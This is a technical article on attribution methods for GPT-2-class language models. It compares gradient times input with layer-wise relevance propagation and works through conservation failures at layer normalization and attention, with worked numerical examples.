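# Relevance propagation versus gradient times input in GPT-2-class transformers

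## Gradient times input and relevance propagation in a GPT-2 block

Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for dividing a neural network's output among the parts of its input. Each starts from one output number, works backward through the network, and gives every input part a signed attribution score (or relevance) for how much it contributed. In a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or word fragments. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient for comparing the two methods because it is small enough for researchers to check the scores by experiment.

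Take the text "The keys to the cabinet", and suppose that GPT-2 rates "are" above "is" as the next word. Which of the earlier tokens made it do so? A grammarian would point to "keys", the subject, and would treat "cabinet" as a distraction, a singular noun that happens to stand next to the verb. Whether GPT-2's output depends on the same word is a separate question, and an empirical one. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, test attribution methods on sentences of this kind. The number they explain is a logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for one candidate next token, so here the difference is

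$$f = \text{logit}_{\text{are}} - \text{logit}_{\text{is}}.$$

Raising both verbs' logits equally leaves $f$ unchanged. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so $f$ is also the logarithm of the odds of "are" against "is". When $f = 2$, "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is".

For $f = 2$, some invented scores might be 0.1 for "The", 2.4 for "keys", 0.0 for "to", 0.1 for "the" and −0.6 for "cabinet". By these scores, "keys" pushed the model toward "are" and "cabinet" pushed it back toward "is". The scores add up to exactly $f$, a property called conservation (also completeness or efficiency). Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model's output actually depends on. If the 2.4 is faithful to GPT-2, changing "keys" should change $f$ much more than changing "to".

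Gradient times input gets its scores as follows. The network represents token $t$ by a vector $x_t$ with entries $x_{t,d}$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, gives the derivative of $f$ with respect to each entry. The score is then

$$R_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}}.$$

The gradient alone describes only the effect of a small change to the input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses the example of a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, but the user usually wants to know what makes it a car in the first place. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a feature a large score only if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it.

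### From embeddings to logits

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks and 124 million parameters, and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters, and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. All the blocks have the same layout, so it is enough to follow one.

Before the first block, the model looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a second learned vector for its position. The sum is $x_t$, the starting state of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. A block makes two such additions:

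$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x))_t, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x_t)).$$

Layer normalization (LN) subtracts the mean of the 768 entries at each position, divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant inside the square root to prevent division by zero), and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. GPT-2 normalizes the input to each sublayer without changing the residual stream itself. BERT, which many attribution studies use, normalizes after each sublayer.

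Attention moves information between positions. In the smallest model it has 12 heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ of 64 numbers each. For position $t$ the head then computes

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{64})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,v_s.$$

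The first formula is a softmax, which turns the query–key matches into positive attention weights that sum to one over position $t$ and all earlier positions. The queries and keys therefore determine how much weight a head gives each position, and the values determine what information it takes from there. For example, a head at "cabinet" could put most of its weight on "keys" and copy a value vector that encodes "plural". A final matrix maps the outputs of all the heads back to 768 numbers, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

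The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. One matrix expands the normalized vector to four times its width, a nonlinear activation function transforms each number individually, and a second matrix reduces the width back to 768.

After the last block, the model normalizes the vector at each position once more and takes the dot product of the result with an output vector $U_w$ for each of its 50,257 vocabulary entries $w$. These dot products are the logits. Our quantity $f$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" at the last position $T$, so $f = \text{LN}(x_T)\cdot(U_{\text{are}} - U_{\text{is}})$.

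This matters for "keys" because the model predicts the verb at the last position, "cabinet", and only attention moves information between positions. Any effect of "keys" on the verb therefore passes through at least one attention layer, the normalization before that layer, and the final normalization. A backward method has to go back through the same layers to assign credit to "keys", so if it handles them wrongly, its score for "keys" is unlikely to be right.

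### The linear layer, where the two methods agree

Much of the block is linear: the query, key and value matrices, the output matrix, both MLP matrices, the additions to the residual stream and the dot product with $U_w$. For such a layer LRP has a basic rule, which comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Let the layer compute $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, and suppose that the backward pass has already reached the outputs and given them relevances $R_j$. Each input then receives

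$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

The rule distributes each output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input's contribution to the sum. The stabilizer $\varepsilon$, a small positive number, keeps the fraction from growing without bound when $z_j$ is close to zero.

Two inputs and one output are enough to see the rule at work. Let $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, with weights 3 and −2. The contributions are 6 and −2, so $z = 4$. Let the rest of the network simply halve this number, so that $f = 2$ and the relevance of $z$ is 2. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the rule gives

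$$R_1 = \tfrac{6}{4}\cdot 2 = 3, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{-2}{4}\cdot 2 = -1.$$

Gradient times input gives the same scores as LRP. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, and multiplying it by the input 2 gives 3. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, and multiplying it by the input 1 gives −1. The scores sum to $f$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the LRP scores would be 2.993 and −0.998, and the stabilizer would absorb about 0.005 of the relevance.

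The agreement is general. Start from gradient times input, apply the chain rule, then multiply and divide by $z_j$:

$$x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\left(z_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}R_j.$$

Arras and colleagues, who give this proof, point out a practical advantage of the gradient route: it never computes the fraction, so it needs no stabilizer. (A bias, a constant that the layer adds to $z_j$, absorbs some relevance on either route.)

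Montavon and colleagues show that gradient times input also decomposes the output exactly in a deep network that has no biases and whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. So in GPT-2, LRP and gradient times input can differ only at the normalizations, inside attention, and at the MLP's activation function.

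### Checking conservation one layer at a time

To find out what happens at those layers, it helps to write gradient times input as if it were itself a redistribution rule. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, do this for an arbitrary layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$. By definition $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ and $R(y_j) = y_j\,\partial f/\partial y_j$. Write $J_{ji}$ for the derivative of output $y_j$ with respect to input $x_i$. The chain rule then connects the two gradients:

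$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j J_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

Multiply both sides by $x_i$ and replace $\partial f/\partial y_j$ with $R(y_j)/y_j$. The result is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,J_{ji}}{y_j}\,R(y_j),$$

where $0/0$ counts as 0. No score has changed. For a linear layer $J_{ji}$ is just $w_{ij}$, and the LRP rule reappears. But the formula also covers layers that are not linear, and it makes explicit how much of each output's relevance goes to each input.

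Summing over the inputs gives a test for conservation:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j c_j\,R(y_j), \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{y_j}\sum_i x_i\,J_{ji}.$$

If every $c_j$ equals 1, the layer conserves relevance. When all the layer's inputs increase by one percent, output $j$ grows by about $c_j$ percent. A linear layer without a bias has $c_j = 1$. A layer that squares its input has $c_j = 2$, so it doubles the relevance passed from output to input. For example, with $x = 3$ and $f = y = 9$, the input receives a relevance of $3 \times 6 = 18$. If a layer's output does not depend on the overall size of its input, then $c_j = 0$ and the input relevances sum to zero.

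Additions to the residual stream conserve relevance. If one entry of the stream is 3, a sublayer adds 1 to it, and the gradient at the sum is 0.5, then the sum has relevance 2, of which 1.5 goes to the old entry and 0.5 to the sublayer's output. Conservation fails almost completely in layer normalization, and it does not hold in general for attention either.

If every component conserves relevance, so does the whole network. But the network can also conserve relevance overall when some components do not, because a surplus in one layer can cancel a deficit in another. Checking conservation layer by layer is therefore a stronger test than checking only the total at the input.

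### Where the methods came from

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to score the input pixels of image classifiers. They defined it by the conservation constraint, which many different rules can satisfy. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) presented an early adaptation of LRP to the transformer. It used LRP to rank attention heads, so it stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest, before reaching the input tokens. Ali and colleagues then used the check above to locate the failures of gradient times input, and they replaced its implicit rules at layer normalization and attention with rules that conserve relevance. This variant is called CP-LRP. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues proposed different rules for attention that also give relevance to the queries and keys.

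Both transformer papers reported better results than gradient times input, but not for GPT-2. Ali and colleagues used graph transformers and text classifiers initialized from BERT; Achtibat and colleagues used LLaMA 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since later studies have tested both variants on GPT-2 itself. LRP is still closely related to the gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP for forecasting models as the input multiplied by a gradient, with altered backward rules at a few kinds of layer.

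### Conservation is not faithfulness

A method can satisfy conservation and still be incorrect, because conservation constrains only the total of the relevance scores. For example, we could assign $f/5$ to each of the five tokens in "The keys to the cabinet" without looking inside GPT-2, and conservation would hold exactly.

Bach and colleagues made this point when they introduced the method. Their counterexample is a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the two-input layer above, where the contributions to $z = 4$ were 6 and −2, this rule gives the first input $4 \times 6/8 = 3$ and the second $4 \times 2/8 = 1$. These scores add up to 4 as required, but the second has the wrong sign, since setting $x_2$ to zero raises $z$ from 4 to 6. Achtibat and colleagues therefore require faithfulness as well as conservation, meaning that the decomposition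 should approximate the behaviour of the original function as closely as possible.

A failure of conservation doesn't always make an explanation worse. Multiplying every score by ten breaks conservation but keeps the tokens' order and signs, so the same token still ranks as most important. Uneven errors are more harmful, and GPT-2 is prone to them because relevance that returns along the residual stream bypasses the sublayers, while relevance that returns through a sublayer has to cross its normalization. In the example with 1.5 and 0.5, a failure inside the sublayer would wipe out or inflate the 0.5 and leave the 1.5 unchanged. Ali and colleagues had a related concern that some attention heads would get too much weight in the explanation and others too little. Such uneven errors are a decent reason to expect that restoring conservation will improve faithfulness, but they don't prove that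 it will.

Evidence of faithfulness has to come from outside the scores. Montavon and colleagues describe a common procedure that removes features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each removal. The faster the output falls, the better the scores identified what the model was using. This test is not neutral, because the result depends partly on how a feature is removed. GPT-2 may well respond differently when "keys" is replaced with a vector of zeros than when it is replaced with another word.

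## Layer normalization: cancelled scores and the frozen divisor

The smallest GPT-2 contains 25 layer normalizations, two in each of its 12 blocks and one before the logits. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift for the moment, each one takes $N$ numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance $\text{Var}$ and computes

$$y_j = \frac{x_j - \mu}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{Var}}.$$

The divisor $s$ depends on all $N$ inputs. The derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$ therefore has one part for the subtraction of the mean and another for the divisor:

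$$J_{ji} = \frac{\delta_{ij} - 1/N}{s} - \frac{(x_i-\mu)(x_j-\mu)}{N s^3},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. To check conservation, multiply by $x_i$ and sum over $i$. The subtraction part comes to $(x_j-\mu)/s$, which is $y_j$ itself. In the divisor part, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i(x_i-\mu)$ is the variance, so that part comes to $-y_j\,\text{Var}/s^2$. Dividing the total by $y_j$ gives the same conservation factor $c_j$ for every output, and hence

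$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}}\right)\sum_j R(y_j).$$

This is Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues. Their proof shows that subtracting the mean conserves relevance and that the whole loss comes from the division. The loss is nearly total because $\varepsilon$ is tiny (0.00001 in GPT-2). With a variance of 1, an output relevance of 2 becomes an input relevance of about 0.00002.

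### Why the scores cancel

Double every entry of $x$. The mean doubles, the deviations from the mean double, and so does the divisor (taking $\varepsilon = 0$), so $y$ stays the same. The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, and $f$ can't change. Since $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero, and at $\alpha = 1$ that derivative is

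$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. The gradient is at right angles to the input because moving along the input vector changes only its length, which layer normalization removes.

The individual scores need not be zero. Take $x = (1, 2, 6)$ and explain the third output. The mean is 3, the variance is 14/3 and the divisor is 2.160, so $y_3 = 3/2.160 = 1.389$. The gradient of $y_3$ is (0.044, −0.055, 0.011), and multiplying it by the input gives the scores

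$$(0.044,\; -0.110,\; 0.066),$$

which sum to 0. The entry with the largest score in absolute value is the 2, although $y_3$ is large because of the 6.

### The LN rule

Ali and colleagues repair this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. Layer normalization is then a linear layer whose weights are $(\delta_{ij} - 1/N)/s$, and the basic LRP rule applies to it. The constant $s$ appears in both numerator and denominator and drops out, which leaves the LN rule:

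$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j).$$

For $y_3$ in the example, the denominator is the centred entry, 3. The three numerators are −1/3, −2/3 and 4, so the inputs receive −1/9, −2/9 and 12/9 of the relevance:

$$(-0.154,\; -0.309,\; 1.852).$$

These sum to 1.389, as they should.

Nobody has to program this formula. In PyTorch, the usual library for such models, `detach()` makes backpropagation treat a quantity as a constant. It is enough to write the normalization as

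$$y_j = \frac{x_j - \mu}{[\,s\,]_{\text{detach()}}}$$

and compute gradient times input as before. The forward pass gives exactly the same numbers. The learned scale, which multiplies each $y_j$ by its own constant, fits into the linear layer without difficulty, while the learned shift absorbs some relevance like any other bias.

In the original paper, Ali and colleagues describe the mean and variance as averages over the activations of a channel and define $N$ as the number of tokens in the sequence, which could mislead a reader who applies the paper to GPT-2. GPT-2 averages over the 768 entries of one token's vector. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, state this explicitly for the models they study, which include two sizes of GPT-2. The algebra holds for any $N$ numbers that a layer normalizes together, but the choice of numbers determines which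 scores cancel. In GPT-2 they cancel separately at every position, so relevance that returns through a normalization at "keys" sums to zero at "keys", regardless of the scores at "cabinet".

### From one layer to the whole of GPT-2

It doesn't follow that every token in GPT-2 gets a score of zero, because the residual stream also carries each vector past the sublayers unchanged, so part of the gradient avoids the inner normalizations. But every path to the logits goes through the final normalization. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the sum of the scores in the complete model can be calculated exactly.

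Let $x_t^k$ be the residual stream at position $t$ after $k$ sublayers, and let $h_t^k$ be the vector that sublayer $k$ adds there, so $x_t^k = x_t^{k-1} + h_t^k$. The smallest GPT-2 has $K = 24$ sublayers. Let $g_t^k$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_t^k$, including all effects through later layers. Because $h_t^k$ is added to the residual stream, the gradient of $f$ with respect to $h_t^k$ is also $g_t^k$, and the gradient-times-input score of $h_t^k$ is $h_t^k \cdot g_t^k$.

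Going back one sublayer, the gradient has two parts:

$$g_t^{k-1} = g_t^k + b_t^k.$$

Here $g_t^k$ comes back along the residual stream and $b_t^k$ comes back through sublayer $k$. The sublayer receives $x_t^{k-1}$ only after normalization, so rescaling $x_t^{k-1}$ would not affect the sublayer's output at any position. By the argument above, $x_t^{k-1}\cdot b_t^k = 0$. Therefore

$$x_t^{k-1}\cdot g_t^{k-1} = x_t^{k-1}\cdot g_t^k = x_t^k\cdot g_t^k - h_t^k\cdot g_t^k.$$

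Each step back subtracts one sublayer's score. At the top of the stack, $x_T^K\cdot g_T^K = 0$ at the last position because of the final normalization. At earlier positions $g_t^K$ is zero, because the model doesn't use their final vectors to predict this verb. Working down to the input gives

$$R_t = x_t^0\cdot g_t^0 = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_t^k\cdot g_t^k, \qquad \sum_t R_t = -\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_t^k\cdot g_t^k.$$

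The input scores sum to the negative of the total score of all sublayer outputs, both overall and at each position. Scoring only the token vector would omit the position vector's share. The derivation does not depend on what a sublayer computes, so it covers biases, the softmax and the MLP's nonlinearity.

The formula does not relate the total to $f$. If the attention and MLP layers at "keys" write vectors whose scores favour "are" on balance, the input score of "keys" is negative. If "keys" affects the verb only through the first attention layer, where a head copies its plural feature to a later position, no gradient reaches "keys" through the residual stream. Its score is then exactly zero, however much the verb depends on that head.

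Ali and colleagues measured the failure on other kinds of models. They compared relevance on the two sides of a layer normalization and observed the collapse that the proposition predicts. They also plotted each example's output score against the sum of its input scores, for a transformer that classifies film reviews and a graph transformer (Graphormer) that recognizes handwritten digits. When LRP froze both the divisors and the attention weights, the two numbers were nearly equal, and they attributed the small remaining differences to biases. Gradient times input was much further off, and on the digits its sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. They call that result surprising and don't explain it. The minus sign in the formula above may be part of the reason, since Graphormer also normalizes before each sublayer, but that is a guess. Because LRP froze the divisors and the attention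 weights together, the plots can't be used to tell how much of the improvement comes from the divisors.

### Why lost relevance can change a ranking

Shrinking every token's score by the same factor doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the ranking can get worse only if some parts of the input are treated differently from others.

That is what happens, and the difference between the two gradients shows how. Let $\tilde x$ be the centred input to a normalization and let $g^{\text{frozen}}$ be the gradient with the divisor held constant. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and no learned shift, the ordinary gradient at the final normalization is

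$$g = g^{\text{frozen}} - \frac{f}{\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2}\,\tilde x.$$

Now take any vector $C$ that is one of the addends of $x$, such as the token's own embedding or the output of one sublayer. With $\tilde C$ for its centred version, its score is

$$C\cdot g = C\cdot g^{\text{frozen}} - p_C f, \qquad p_C = \frac{\tilde C\cdot\tilde x}{\lVert \tilde x\rVert^2}.$$

The fractions $p_C$ sum to one over all the addends. Gradient times input thus subtracts from each addend's frozen score a share of $f$ that depends on how much the addend contributes to the length of the vector, so the scores do not all shrink by the same proportion. An addend that makes the vector longer without favouring either verb gets a negative score, while one that favours "are" and adds little length keeps nearly all of its frozen score.

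A small version of GPT-2 with one position and one sublayer shows what the inner normalizations then do. The embedding is (1, 1, 2) and the sublayer adds (0, 1, 4), so the final normalization again receives (1, 2, 6) and the output to explain is 1.389. With the divisor frozen, the embedding scores 0.309 and the sublayer's output scores 1.080. The deductions are 3/14 and 11/14 of the output, or 0.298 and 1.091, which leaves 0.011 for the embedding and −0.011 for the sublayer.

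Next, the sublayer's −0.011 passes back through the sublayer to the inner normalization, which splits it into scores that sum to zero. The input's total is therefore 0.011, all from the residual stream, which is the negative of the sublayer's score, as the formula requires. If both divisors are frozen instead, and the sublayer is linear without biases, the sublayer's 1.080 reaches the input and the total is 1.389. In the full model, the scores at risk of cancelling are therefore those of tokens that matter mainly through sublayer outputs. One such token is "keys", which can affect the verb only through attention.

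### Is it legitimate to freeze the divisor?

Arras and colleagues list the constant standard deviation among the "simplifying assumptions" of decomposition methods. They note that gradient methods don't need this assumption, but explain the derivative of the logit rather than the logit itself. Freezing the divisor gives a function that agrees with GPT-2 at the original input but differs from it elsewhere. If (1, 2, 6) doubles to (2, 4, 12), the true $y_3$ stays at 1.389, while the function with a frozen divisor gives 2.777. The ordinary gradient correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input, while the frozen gradient generally does not.

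For larger changes the comparison is less one-sided. In the three-number example one can set each entry to zero in turn, recompute everything including the divisor, and see how far $y_3$ falls:

| Entry | Gradient times input | Frozen divisor | Fall in $y_3$ when the entry is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0.044 | −0.154 | 0.052 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | −0.110 | −0.309 | −0.008 |
| $x_3 = 6$ | 0.066 | 1.852 | 2.613 |

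Gradient times input is closer for the two small entries, and the LN rule gives $x_1$ a score with the wrong sign. But the output depends overwhelmingly on $x_3$, and only the LN rule's scores reflect that.

The problem with gradient times input is the multiplication by $x$, which measures how $f$ responds when the vector for "keys" becomes longer or shorter. Normalization makes that response zero by construction, because the first attention layer would receive the same numbers even if the vector shrank by 99 percent. Someone who asks whether "keys" matters usually wants to know what would happen if another word replaced it, which would change the vector's direction. Gradient times input can therefore be a poor measure of whether the word matters, even when the gradient is right about every infinitesimal change. This objection doesn't show that a frozen divisor gives the right answer.

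Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue for freezing the divisor in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A normalized vector has a fixed length, so when one of its parts grows, the normalization scales down the others, and when a part is removed, the normalization amplifies the rest. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, and they argue that it therefore underestimates the part's importance.

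The one-sublayer model is an extreme case of this. With only the embedding (1, 1, 2), the result is 1.414, slightly more than the original 1.389. With only the sublayer's output (0, 1, 4), it is 1.373. Each vector alone produces about the whole output, so either can be removed if the other remains. The gradient scores of 0.011 and −0.011 reflect that correctly, but they are useless for explaining where the 1.389 came from. For that purpose, 0.309 and 1.080 are a reasonable division.

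How much the divisor moves in a real model is a matter for measurement. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a language model to compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier part. They define an attention head's direct effect as the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit with the final normalization held linear, which is its frozen-divisor score at that layer. If $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect and nothing but the final divisor responds, moving from $s$ to $s'$, then the logit changes by

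$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

With a frozen divisor, only $\Delta\text{DE}$ would remain. They replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M, a model about as large as the smallest GPT-2, with the same head's output on unrelated text, and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens. When they set the head's output to zero instead, the divisor shrank on all of these tokens. They estimate that changes in the divisor account for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

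Even a small change in the divisor matters, because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head gives $s/s' = 1.02$. Rescaling raises the logit by 0.2 and losing the head's contribution lowers it by 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The frozen score of 0.5 is more than 50 percent too high. Gradient times input is more accurate here because the head's share of the length is about 2 percent, which makes its score roughly $0.5 - 0.02\times 10 = 0.3$.

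The ordinary gradient therefore predicts the effect of removing one small component just before the final normalization better than the LN rule does. The case for the LN rule is stronger for components that carry overlapping information and for input tokens, because replacing a token is a large change and its influence passes through several normalizations. The choice also depends on what one wants to know, since a frozen score describes how the output is made up at the present scale, while an experiment that removes one component lets the scale adjust. The two can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

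The remaining question is whether freezing the divisor improves explanations of whole models. When Edin and colleagues removed freezing from their own attribution method, token-deletion scores usually got worse, though results were mixed on one of the five models. Copies of GPT-2 retrained without layer normalization allow a more direct check because they have no divisor to freeze.

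## Attention: the softmax gradient and frozen attention weights

Attention also breaks conservation, for a different reason. A head's output depends on each token it reads in two ways. The word "keys" affects a head at "cabinet" through its value vector, which the head copies, and through its key vector, which helps set the weight of the copy. Gradient times input credits both paths, and the credits add up to the wrong total.

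### Where the extra relevance comes from

For one head at one position, let $e_s = q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{64}$ be the attention score of position $s$ before the softmax, and let $a_s$ be the attention weight after it. The head's output is $o = \sum_s a_s v_s$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to $o$, and let $u_s = v_s\cdot g$, which is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_s$. The relevance of the head's output is $R(o) = o\cdot g = \sum_s a_s u_s$.

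The gradient with respect to a value vector is $a_s g$, so the value gets a score of $a_s u_s$. These scores already sum to $R(o)$, which leaves nothing for the queries and keys. But the gradient also flows back through the weights. Raising one attention score increases its own weight and reduces all the others, $\partial a_r/\partial e_s = a_r(\delta_{rs} - a_s)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_s} = \sum_r u_r\,a_r(\delta_{rs} - a_s) = a_s\,(u_s - R(o)).$$

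Every $e_s$ is proportional to the query, so the query's score is

$$R(q) = \sum_s e_s\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_s} = \sum_s a_s\,e_s\,(u_s - R(o)) = \text{Cov}_a(e,u).$$

This is the covariance between the attention scores and the $u_s$, with the attention weights as probabilities. Each $e_s$ is just as much proportional to its key, so the keys' scores add up to the same covariance. The total is

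$$R(q) + \sum_s R(k_s) + \sum_s R(v_s) = R(o) + 2\,\text{Cov}_a(e,u).$$

Summing this over all positions gives Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues. They use the head's input vectors in place of the values because they treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer.

Their proposition assumes that the attention scores and the input vectors are both centred, so that their averages under the attention weights are zero. This is a strange assumption if taken literally, because the weighted average of the inputs is the head's output, which would then also be zero. They say the assumption mainly keeps the equation simple, but the equation holds without it. The general formula in their appendix has two extra terms, one with the mean subtracted from the attention scores and the other with the mean subtracted from the inputs. Centring either variable alone gives the same covariance, so both terms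 equal the covariance without the assumption.

The derivation requires attention scores without biases, but GPT-2 adds biases to its queries and keys. The equation is still exact for the query and key vectors with these biases included. But when relevance is propagated one step further back, to the normalized vectors from which the model computes the queries and keys, the query bias receives some of the relevance. The key bias receives no net relevance because it shifts all of a query's attention scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output.

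### Two keys and one query

Let all the vectors have one entry, so that the scaling factor is 1, and let $f$ be the head's output. The query is 1, the keys are 2 and 0, and the values are 3 and 1. The attention scores are then 2 and 0, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is

$$o = 0.881\times 3 + 0.119\times 1 = 2.762.$$

Gradient times input assigns 2.642 and 0.119 to the two values, and these sum to the whole output. The gradient is $0.881\times(3 - 2.762) = 0.210$ for the first attention score and −0.210 for the second. The query receives $2\times 0.210 + 0\times(-0.210) = 0.420$. The first key also receives 0.420, and the second receives nothing because it is zero. The total is 3.602, which exceeds the output by 0.840, twice the covariance of 0.420 between the attention scores and the values. Neither the scores nor the values are centred here (their weighted averages are 1.762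 and 2.762).

The excess can also be negative. If the two values are swapped, most of the attention weight falls on the smaller one and the output is 1.238. The covariance is −0.420, and the scores sum to 0.398. The two heads have the same attention weights, but gradient times input inflates the first head's relevance by 30 percent and removes two thirds of the second's, so no single constant factor could correct both.

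The error depends on the gap between the attention scores. For values of 3 and 1, the error is zero when the scores are equal, peaks at a gap of about 1.5, and falls almost to zero when the gap is large. Conservation nearly holds at large gaps, but the softmax saturates and its gradient almost vanishes, which is a worse problem.

### Saturated attention

Raising the first key from 2 to 10 changes the attention weights to 0.99995 and 0.00005 and brings the output very close to 3. Gradient times input now gives the query and the first key scores of 0.0009 each. The scores for all inputs sum to 3.002, so the head passes a conservation check with almost no error. But if the first key were 0 instead of 10, the two weights would be equal and the output would fall to 2. That change of 1 is about a thousand times the key's score.

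The cause is the slope of the softmax. With two positions, the derivative of a weight with respect to its own attention score is $a(1-a)$. This is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, 0.105 when it is 0.881, and less than 0.00005 in the saturated head. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats the same vanishing gradient as an obstacle to training and proposes multiplying the softmax by its own input to preserve more of the gradient. A trained GPT-2 uses the ordinary softmax, and the near-zero gradient in the saturated head is correct because a tiny change to the attention score would have almost no effect.

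*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its attention score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For the neglected position above, that is $\log(1/0.000045)\approx 10$, which is the score gap between the two keys. Replacing a word can easily change a score by that much if the head attends to a particular kind of word.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of giving an internal activation its value from another prompt. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the change in the activation. It missed many queries and keys with large true effects, and many of these had large changes in attention weight, as saturation would predict. The paper's fix is to recompute the softmax with the replaced query or key and use the gradient only from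 the attention weights onward. In the example, suppose the first key is 0 on the other prompt. The ordinary estimate is $-10\times 0.00009 = -0.0009$. With the softmax recomputed, the weights change by −0.5 and +0.5, the gradients for the weights are 3 and 1, and the estimate is −1, which is correct.

The recomputation for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. But it needs a second prompt to supply the replacement, while gradient times input uses only one prompt and implicitly compares against a vector of zeros.

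### Compensation between positions

Saturation is not the only way for this gradient to disappear. Since the weights sum to one, the gradient for an attention score can also be written as a sum over the other positions, as Edin and colleagues do:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_s} = a_s\sum_{r\ne s} a_r\,(u_s - u_r).$$

In a saturated head, the dominant position has a small gradient because every other $a_r$ is close to zero. The gradient is also small when two positions share the attention and their values have the same effect on $f$, because $u_s - u_r$ is then close to zero, even though neither weight is near 0 or 1.

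Edin and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, which give an output of 1. If an experimenter suppresses the first attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. The output drops only when both scores are suppressed and the attention moves to the third position. They call this "attention self-repair" and compare it to a firing squad of two soldiers, where stopping either one alone doesn't save the prisoner, so neither appears responsible for the death.

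They also prove a bound for the case where all positions with weights above a small threshold $\epsilon$ have the same $u_s$. For those positions, the gradient with respect to the attention score is at most $\epsilon\,a_s$ in magnitude times the sum of $|u_s - u_r|$ over the positions below the threshold. The gradient with respect to the weight itself, $u_s$, can still be large, in which case the signal is lost in the step back through the softmax.

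To see how common this is, they examined the most important 1 percent of attention weights in language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a case of self-repair when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the $u_s$ of all such positions were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and the dataset. The count depends on thresholds they chose for convenience, and none of these models is GPT-2. However, GPT-2 has everything the mechanism requires. For example, in a text that mentions the plural subject twice, a head that retrieves the subject's number could get it from either mention.

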